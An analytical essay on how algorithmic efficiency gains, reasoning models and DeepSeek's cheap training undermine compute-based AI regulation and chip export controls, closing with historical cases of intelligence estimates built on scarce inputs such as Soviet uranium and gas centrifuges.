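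They then added estimates from the literature for improvements they had not tested: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, 3-fold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into units. This brought the total gain to about 76-fold. If compute needs had halved every 8 months, the gain over the same years would have been about 22,000-fold, so a gap of roughly 290-fold remained.

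Gundlach and colleagues found most of it by varying scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the errors to this curve:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the model's error, 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model could remove, and α describes how quickly extra compute reduces the error. α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. For the LSTM to match the Transformer's error, its compute has to grow as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute. An 8-fold advantage at 10^15 FLOP becomes several thousand-fold at 10^22 FLOP.

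The other scale-dependent improvement concerned how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Until 2022 they followed a rule, known as Kaplan scaling, that made large models too big for the amount of data. Chinchilla scaling then replaced it and corrected this. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit from published formulas instead of testing it. They put it at 3.7-fold for the largest runs of 2023, which used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP on the trend line they chose. At that scale they estimate that the original switch to Transformers was worth 352-fold and all the scale-independent improvements together 2.6-fold. The three factors multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the factors multiply.

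The weak point is the extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments stopped at about 10^17 FLOP and the result depends on the fitted curves continuing for another five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the curve to the measured error at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range includes the 22,000-fold estimate they set out to explain. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had tuned them for as many years as they have tuned Transformers.

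The importance of scale is better supported than the estimate of total progress, because the same two changes account for most of the progress in every sensitivity test. The tests may even understate the importance of scale. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts also grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, both well above the 2-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

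In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach checks the small-scale results against a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and document every record. With data and model size held constant, the speedrun results imply an efficiency gain of about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. The earlier experiments give almost the same long-run average for models trained with 10^18 FLOP. The two sources agree less closely for the years they both cover, 2019 to 2023, when the speedrun implies a total gain of 6.8-fold and the experiments 2.9-fold. Some speedrun tricks may work only on tiny models, and Gundlach also thinks the experiments probably missed some real innovations.

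### How much of the gain comes from data

The usual estimates of "algorithmic progress" include improvements in training data as well as in algorithms. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data explains most of the improvement. Ho, who finds this partly convincing, summarises the evidence: developers have moved from uncurated web pages to heavily filtered and often AI-written text, and they spend billions of dollars on data. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, especially through reinforcement learning.

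Byrnes sorts improvements into five kinds: better data, changes to the core learning algorithm, methods for handling longer texts, engineering that makes better use of the chips, and techniques that add new abilities instead of saving compute. Engineering gains cannot continue indefinitely, because a chip cannot be more than 100% busy. As a rough check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model that matches the performance of GPT-2 from 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might explain 6-fold, better algorithms 5-fold, engineering 2.5-fold and better data 8-fold, but these are guesses chosen to fit the total. In this breakdown, only better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

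The most direct test so far is *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text, then trained models with combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes 3.7-fold. Together they improved it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. Gundlach and colleagues had found the same pattern among the parts of a Transformer.

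Patel and Han warn that their result may not apply to frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one might do better with more text of lower average quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering becomes less useful as compute grows and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The tests were also fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han also think better model designs may have contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a small-scale experiment cannot measure.

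Gundlach disagrees that better text explains most of the gain. GPT-2's developers probably trained it on the same small collection of text ten times or more, whereas newer models usually see each document once. Much of the apparent improvement in data quality could therefore come from using more data and repeating it less. Gundlach estimates that better quality alone accounts for a 2- to 4-fold gain from 2019 to 2024, though this is a rough estimate because the details of GPT-2's training are uncertain. He finds the data explanation more plausible for specialised benchmarks such as advanced mathematics, where developers can collect exactly the kind of material the test requires.

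This dispute bears on where to expect a sudden gain in efficiency. New architectures usually appear in papers that outsiders can read and test, but a company that commissions a much better dataset can keep it private. Observers might then see only a model that performs unexpectedly well for the little compute used to train it.

### Could the data reveal a breakthrough in time?

Each method is better suited to measuring progress over several years than to noticing a sudden change:

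| Method | Typical result, per year | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the cheapest models (MIRI) | 16- to 60-fold | How fast others catch up with a known capability | One wrong compute estimate can create or hide a jump |
| Statistical fit to many models (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | About 3-fold | The average pace of the field | A breakthrough at one developer |
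| Prices of running models (*The Price of Progress*) | About 3-fold | The cost of using a given capability | Changes in training efficiency |
| Controlled training runs (Patel and Han) | About 1.6-fold | The effect of a known method or dataset | Secret methods, and gains that appear only at large scale |

If efficiency normally improves 10-fold a year, as Ho guesses, and a breakthrough multiplies that rate by 5, compute needs would fall 50-fold in a year. Ho's 80% interval extends up to 50-fold, so there was already about a 10% chance that the ordinary rate was at least that high. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 50-fold fall is only about 2.3 times as likely with the breakthrough as without it. Seeing such a fall should therefore raise an analyst's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from, say, 5% to about 11%, which is hardly enough to justify rewriting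 a law.

An analyst could do better by applying one method every year and looking for a change in its results. Many of the flaws behind Ho's wide interval would affect each year similarly and partly cancel out, but individual models would still vary widely. Mertens and colleagues found that, among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, even after adjusting for release period. If this variation also follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one model in eight is at least 5 times as efficient as is typical for its developer, even without a breakthrough. Only about one in a hundred is at least 30 times as efficient, so a breakthrough of that size would be much easier to notice. To distinguish a 5-fold gain clearly from ordinary variation, the analyst would need to average about four independent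 models that used the new method, and developers might take months to release them.

These calculations require knowing how much compute each model used. Without that figure, an outsider who sees a strong new model cannot tell whether it came from more efficient training or more compute. Measures of capability avoid this problem, and Ho and colleagues report that their common scale can be used to detect a rapid acceleration. That would help if a leading company used a breakthrough in efficiency to build a much stronger model. But if a small developer used it to match last year's best model, the frontier would not advance, so these measures could miss the same kind of model that a compute threshold would miss.

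Once a new method is public, controlled experiments could measure its gain faster. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight Nvidia V100s, which were already several generations old. A government laboratory could run a similar test within days of a paper's publication. It would probably spot a 5-fold gain that appeared at every scale, but it could easily miss one that depended on scale. According to Forethought, the older and newer rules for dividing compute between model size and data perform about equally well at 10^20 FLOP, so even a test a thousand times larger than the biggest LSTM run would have shown almost no benefit from switching to the newer rule.

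## Two recent shifts: reasoning models and DeepSeek

Between September 2024 and January 2025, two developments tested the assumptions behind compute-based rules. OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released V3 and R1, which came close to the best American models on a small training budget. The first rules were already in place, so researchers can check who expected these developments, which assumptions failed and what governments did next.

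### How reasoning models work

An ordinary language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Developers give a reasoning model further training on worked solutions that show each step, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1, but DeepSeek's paper on R1 explains a similar method. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution earns a reward r, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

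advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely, and nobody has to grade the reasoning. In an early version that skipped the worked solutions, DeepSeek's model improved from 15.6% to 71% on an American mathematics competition.

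Models trained like this also benefit more from inference scaling, because they can use the extra time to check their work or try another approach. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text per question with extended thinking on.

### How much training compute they replaced

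Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain by fitting a curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of older GPT models. It used the curve to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much as it used. Comparisons between other pairs of models and on mathematics tests gave multiples between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

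Epoch AI considers this gain plausibly larger than that of the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks. Whether it is larger depends on the scale at which the two are compared. Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage of about 8-fold for the Transformer in small models but extrapolated it to 352-fold for the largest training runs of 2023. The estimate for reasoning is also rough, because it relies on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built from and doesn't account for other improvements made in the meantime.

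A threshold that counts every FLOP of training would still miss much of the gain from reasoning models. Epoch AI inferred from the Claude models that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to this gain. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributes roughly a factor of three, and the thresholds do not count the compute used for longer thinking.

The improvement was broad but uneven. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially none, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing. Mathematics and programming gained most, probably because a computer can check the answers. This is a problem for safety rules because some dangerous tasks, such as writing a program that breaks into a computer, are just as easy to check.

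Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four capability measures were best described by a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models.

The clearest comparison became public only in late 2026. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3, o1's successor, predicted text about equally well after pre-training but scored 127 and 149 on a common capability scale. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of that 22-point gap. By comparison, the three leading models listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* in September 2026 were within four points of each other.

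### Who saw reasoning models coming

Most of the ideas behind o1 were public before its release in September 2024. Google researchers showed in 2022 that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, and OpenAI published work in 2023 on rewarding correct steps in mathematical solutions. Journalists had also reported on a secret reasoning project at OpenAI. Policy researchers knew that such techniques could matter. Months before o1, Heim and Koessler gave a range of 5- to 20-fold for gains from refinements after pre-training, and the gain that Epoch AI later estimated falls within that range.

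So experts had foreseen the type of problem and its rough size, but they had not established which technique would work so widely, or when. The failed assumption was that capability tracks training compute closely enough to rank models. GPT-5 is the clearest counterexample. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks.

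The explanation is partly economic. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company could spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on older post-training methods, or get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new methods. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, specialised training data and time, while competitors were taking its customers. The saving applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

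A year after o1's release, California closed an obvious loophole by counting reinforcement learning toward its 10^26 FLOP threshold, but this adds little to the count when reinforcement learning is a small share of the total. Epoch AI also found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. GPT-4 is usually estimated to have taken roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of those models used less than about 6 × 10^25. Many of the best models from the two years before California adopted its threshold would therefore have been below it.

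### Caputo's argument and the pretraining wall

In January 2025, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo argued that governments had tied their AI laws to one way of making progress, larger pre-training runs. The largest runs were a convenient bottleneck because few companies could afford them, and regulators could monitor those companies or restrict their access to chips. Caputo thought that pre-training might be reaching its limits and that companies were turning to reasoning instead. He called the level of capability attainable through pre-training alone the "pretraining frontier". If that frontier stopped advancing, more companies would reach it and then compete by other methods, which would make regulation more diffuse and complex.

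The premise about a wall was reasonable at the time. Lee's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024) described a year in which the leading companies released small models with surprisingly strong performance instead of much larger and better ones. GPT-4.5, a very large model, seemed to confirm the pattern in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that OpenAI quietly retired GPT-4.5.

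Estimates of training compute since then show a pause in the best models but no lasting limit:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2 to 6 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 |
| Largest models of 2026 | 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

The Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI, which also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The last figure, which is much less certain, comes from *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post that covers only pre-training and attributes that amount to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly GPT-5.5. If that figure is right, the largest runs grew about 65-fold between early 2023 and mid-2026, or roughly 3.6-fold a year, slightly below the long-run rate.

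Epoch AI had predicted the recovery. In September 2025, it argued that reinforcement learning was expanding so quickly that it would soon take up a large share of companies' training budgets, and that further expansion would then require larger overall budgets. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. The limited evidence available is consistent with this prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model partly to "big bets" on pre-training. *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), an article on the Chinese gaming site 3DM, reports an interview in which OpenAI's president said the company had trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's top chips, its first cluster of that size.

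OpenAI's own measurements are better evidence about what pre-training achieved. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released figures for how well successive OpenAI models predicted text after pre-training. The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

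The same data can support both sides of the debate over whether pre-training has hit a wall. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from later stages of training. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. However, OpenAI tested its models on only a small sample of its own code, and a change in how the models split text into fragments may have distorted the comparison.

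They also do not show whether the recent improvement came from more compute or better methods. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without it, an outsider cannot tell whether thresholds are becoming more or less reliable. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong comment on the METR analysis, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. In that case, the wall was largely one company's engineering trouble, and the sharp improvement in 2026 is partly a one-off recovery.

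Caputo's conclusion has therefore held up better than his premise. Companies went back to larger pre-training runs, which keeps the most advanced models above the thresholds, but reinforcement learning still produces differences between models that look identical after pre-training. The same weakness affects a newer proposal. Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits based on log-perplexity and other measures, and to cross them only as safety research advances. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies for Anthropic that log-perplexity is an excellent research tool but does not account for reinforcement learning.

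Policymakers also misread the pause. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, an essay written shortly after GPT-5's release, reports that Washington quickly decided the model was a failure and that AI would not improve much more. GPT-5 was in fact among the best models available. It used only modest training compute because its method was more efficient, and that should have made officials more concerned about a compute threshold.

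### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 with a technical report that gave unusually exact figures for its training. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The report states that this covers only the final run and excludes earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, and pre-training took less than two months.

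The report does not give a total in FLOP, but a standard approximation does:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words and word fragments. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. That works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. The LessWrong post *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives nearly the same figure for a later version of R1, and puts it at 100 to 200 times less than the figure for GPT-4.5.

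DeepSeek released R1, which added reasoning to V3, on 20 January 2025, four months after o1's first release. R1 performed about as well as o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek later put the extra training at about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, roughly 5% on top of V3's training. These figures don't include all the compute that contributed to R1's performance. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek had partly distilled V3 from an earlier reasoning model of its own.

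On 27 January 2025, a month after DeepSeek published the cost of V3, Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion, because investors feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. So far that fear has proved wrong. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

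### A shock or a point on the trend

Langan Riekhof and Lin use R1 as their model case of a strategic technological surprise. They argue that it shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, who could follow Chinese progress through academic publications, patents and commercial activity. In their view, officials missed it because they did not talk to those researchers often enough. They also see a failure of imagination. Observers of China assumed that progress required the most advanced hardware, and did not consider that engineers without it might write software to fit the strengths and weaknesses of the chips they had.

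Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued instead in January 2025 that V3 was about where the existing trend in costs would have put it, and that the new development was a Chinese company getting there first. Amodei had an interest in this reading, as a competitor of DeepSeek and a supporter of export controls, but a rough calculation is consistent with it. V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute and came out 21 months later. At the common estimate of threefold efficiency gains a year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 should have fallen almost sevenfold in that time.

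V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so the true gain was larger. But it would have to be about nine times larger to exceed the tenfold yearly rate that Anson Ho considers most likely, so V3 is a poor example of an efficiency breakthrough, at least in terms of FLOP.

The two readings mostly explain different things. Anyone who extrapolated the trend in 2023 could have predicted that a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would produce a model like GPT-4 by the end of 2024, but not that a Chinese company would do it on H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the original American export controls by slowing the connections between chips. DeepSeek reserved part of each chip to manage communication with the others, overlapped that communication with calculation, and did much of the arithmetic in a less precise number format that runs faster. These techniques weakened export controls by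 reducing the time and money needed to train V3, but they did not reduce the number of operations. The mixture-of-experts design did reduce it, which weakened compute thresholds.

I think the failure of imagination is therefore the less important half of Langan Riekhof and Lin's diagnosis.

The decisive figures about DeepSeek's model had been public for a month before the panic and were easy to interpret. But no one had told officials that a model trained with a third of the European threshold's compute could compete with American products.

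### Export controls after DeepSeek

V3 is weak evidence that chip controls fail. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023 and computed about as fast as the unrestricted version, so DeepSeek trained V3 on hardware that the first controls had barely weakened. A fair test requires models built after the rules tightened.

American controls on chip exports to China have both tightened and loosened. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, which suits it to running reasoning models. The government reversed that decision in the summer, and in January 2026 it also created a way to export the more powerful H200. November's rule on rented chips then tightened the controls again. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) says the rule also limits Chinese chip designers'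 access to foreign factories. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For comparison, Epoch AI wrote in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that it expects any frontier capability to be widely available in less than a year through open models that run on a personal computer.

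A short lag does not show that the chips are unimportant. Suppose that American developers have R times as much compute as Chinese ones, that training compute grows k-fold a year in both countries, and that both have the same methods. The expected lag in years is:

log R / log (k × g)

The table uses Epoch AI's fivefold yearly growth for k and several compute gaps from Rhodium Group's scenarios:

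| American compute advantage (R) | Lag if g = 3 | Lag if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 6 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 12 | 11 months | 8 months |
| 17 | 13 months | 9 months |

A sixfold disadvantage would thus produce a lag of five to eight months, close to the one observed. The calculation is crude because Rhodium Group compares national totals, and one Chinese company with a large share of the country's chips could do better than those totals imply. Still, it suggests why controls can create a large hardware disadvantage but only a few months' delay when effective compute grows 15-fold or more every year.

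Distillation could shorten the lag further. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and the number of exchanges is not a measure of how much the resulting models improved. But if distillation explains much of the Chinese models' performance, the lag is weak evidence of what their developers could achieve alone, and chip controls cannot stop distillation.

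Chinese companies have also used smuggled and rented chips, and they have not kept up with the frontier, so their record does not disprove the assumption that restricting chips restricts capability. Computing capacity built on Chinese chips is also still small. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

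Rhodium Group estimates how much enforcement could change the American advantage in computing power. If Washington let Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers, the advantage would peak at sevenfold in 2027 and fall to between threefold and fivefold by 2030. If Washington closed the routes for smuggling and renting and withdrew the H200 licences, the advantage in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. By the table above, that doubling would add about three months to the lag. How well the advantage lasted would then depend mostly on Chinese factories. In 2030 it could be anywhere from fivefold, if they expand production quickly, to seventeenfold, if they do not. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course between the two policies is most likely.

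## Historical surprises in which control or estimates rested on a scarce input

American chip controls restrict a scarce input, as Western governments tried to do with uranium after 1945. The United States and Britain secured the best ore, and American intelligence then based its estimates of when the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb partly on how much uranium the country seemed to have. Later controls on bomb materials relied on the assumption that enriching uranium took an enormous plant, and internet encryption relies on the assumption that an attacker cannot do enough computation to break it. Both assumptions, and the earlier one that Soviet uranium was scarce, failed at least in part.

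### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) expected a shortage of uranium to slow the Soviet bomb. The CIA historian Steury recounts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) that the United States had a near-monopoly of ore containing at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 to 2%. A British and American trust took control of foreign sources, and Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. ORE's analysts assumed these restrictions were working.

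Their forecasts became "more precise but less accurate", in Steury's words, as they studied the question further:

| Date of estimate | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
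| 24 August 1949 | The same as in July 1948 |

The July 1948 dates come from the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum from the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, to President Truman. Hillenkoetter called mid-1950 the earliest date by which a bomb was "remotely possible" and added that "the most probable date is believed to be mid-1953". He also reported that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. The analysts therefore raised their forecast of how many bombs the Soviet Union could have by 1955, to at most 20 if the first came in 1953 or 50 if it came in 1950, but they did not change the dates. They had also learned that Soviet leaders were unhappy with the project's progress in the summer of 1947, which may have made a late date easier to believe.

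The best evidence against the uranium estimates came from a chemical plant near Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany. An engineer there reported in December 1946 that the plant was sending very pure calcium to the Soviet Union. By January the shipments had reached 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody could have needed so much of it for anything else. Later in 1947, shipping papers showed that three rail cars of it had gone to Elektrostal, near Moscow, where captured German specialists were already processing uranium.

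Calculations from the calcium suggested that Soviet factories could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. ORE believed that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide and another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, which production at that rate would have used up in less than four years. In June 1947 its analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, but they rejected that explanation because the known uranium could not support them, and concluded that the Soviet Union had at most a small experimental reactor. Soviet miners were already working usable deposits in the Urals, but Western analysts had no direct evidence of them.

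ORE's worst case was much more accurate than its main forecast. In it, ORE assumed the Soviet Union would go from a small reactor to a bomb as fast as the United States had, in the 31 months from December 1942 to July 1945. Counting 31 months from June 1947 gave January 1950, about four months too late. The first Soviet reactor had actually started in December 1946, and the bomb followed 32 months later.

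Steury considers the American timeline an invalid guide to Soviet progress, because Soviet scientists had help from published reports, spies and German experts, and knew for certain that a bomb could work. Yet the two countries took almost the same time over this stage. The more serious mistake was to expect that isolation from foreign supplies would delay the Soviet bomb by several more years. Steury thinks this expectation probably explains the 1953 date.

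Even a correct count of Soviet uranium would not have determined how many bombs could be made from it. Arneson, a State Department official, signed a memorandum with a calculation of the Soviet stockpile for 1957, based on 2,500 tons of uranium metal. The calculation assumed that Soviet reactors would extract twice as much plutonium from each ton as American reactors had so far, because a country short of uranium would accept the extra risk. Without that assumption, the maximum stockpile could be as little as half that size. A count of chips has the same limitation, because what they can produce depends on how efficiently developers use them.

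The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. According to Burr (2009), the United States found out because the Air Force had been flying weather planes with special filters over the northern Pacific to catch radioactive debris from a test. On 3 September, one flew from Japan to Alaska, where a Geiger counter detected radioactivity on its filters.

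This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. The Air Force could check the alarm by sending up more planes. Laboratories then used the known decay rates of the debris's radioactive components to date the explosion to between 27 and 30 August. British flights and rainwater collected by the US Navy supplied further evidence. On 20 September, ORE produced another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date. Truman announced the test three days later.

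The bomb arrived almost four years before that date and about ten months before the earliest one. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite Hillenkoetter's memorandum and put the error at five years or more, but the memorandum's dates do not support this. Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the error was only a few months. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

The loss of the nuclear monopoly helped lead the United States to develop thermonuclear weapons and contributed to NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper that called for massive military spending. The CIA broke up ORE at the end of that year, after the office had also failed to anticipate the Korean War.

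### Gas centrifuges

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form used in uranium bombs, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235. To enrich uranium, the first five nuclear powers all built gaseous diffusion plants, which pump uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. Each barrier enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant needs thousands of stages. The American K-25 building in Tennessee was about half a mile long. Governments that wanted to stop others from enriching uranium could watch for huge buildings, heavy power use and orders for specialised equipment. Watching for these signs was never a complete safeguard, and in 1983 Argentina announced that it had secretly built a small diffusion plant.

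A gas centrifuge does the same job by spinning the gas very fast in a narrow tube. It needs far fewer stages, and a plant can be a hall of small identical machines. It also uses much less electricity. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and it takes about 5,000 of them to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, a standard allowance for one bomb. A diffusion plant uses roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit and a modern centrifuge plant about 50:

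diffusion: 5,000 × 2,400 = 12,000,000 kWh

centrifuges: 5,000 × 50 = 250,000 kWh

The centrifuge plant uses less than 30 kilowatts on average, about as much as two dozen American homes. Simple early machines need several times more, but even that would not stand out in an industrial area. The building could look like an ordinary workshop or warehouse.

*The End of Manhattan* (2012), by the MIT nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, describes how specialists foresaw this. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had developed a practical centrifuge while in Soviet captivity and reproduced it at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. American officials recognised that small countries might use such machines to make bomb material in secret, and they persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their own centrifuge research. Secrecy and export controls then replaced the size of the plant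 as the main defence.

Pakistan evaded both. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs and knowledge of suppliers to Pakistan in 1975. The programme bought many parts from Western companies, often as ordinary industrial goods that did not require a licence. These purchases eventually exposed the programme. In 1978, an order for electrical equipment from a British company led to questions in Parliament, and Britain tightened its controls. The United States cut aid to Pakistan the following year, but the programme continued. Khan's network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

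Outsiders have often learned of centrifuge plants because people disclosed them. An Iranian opposition group publicly exposed the plant at Natanz in 2002. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world, in a building previously used for something else.

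Supplier governments responded by adding centrifuge parts to their control lists. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp reviews centrifuge development in twenty countries and doubts that such controls can work for long, because even developing countries may now be able to build simple centrifuges without foreign help. If so, the spread of nuclear weapons depends increasingly on whether governments want them. Pakistan's reliance on foreign designs and parts suggests that controls can still cause delay, but suppliers are much less likely to notice a programme that makes its own parts.

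### Iraq's electromagnetic separators, 1991

Iraq's secret programme used electromagnetic separators, which were large and inefficient. They send a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, which bends the lighter ions more sharply than the heavier ones. The United States had used hundreds of them, called calutrons, to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It then largely abandoned the method for enrichment because diffusion was cheaper, and published much of the technical information.

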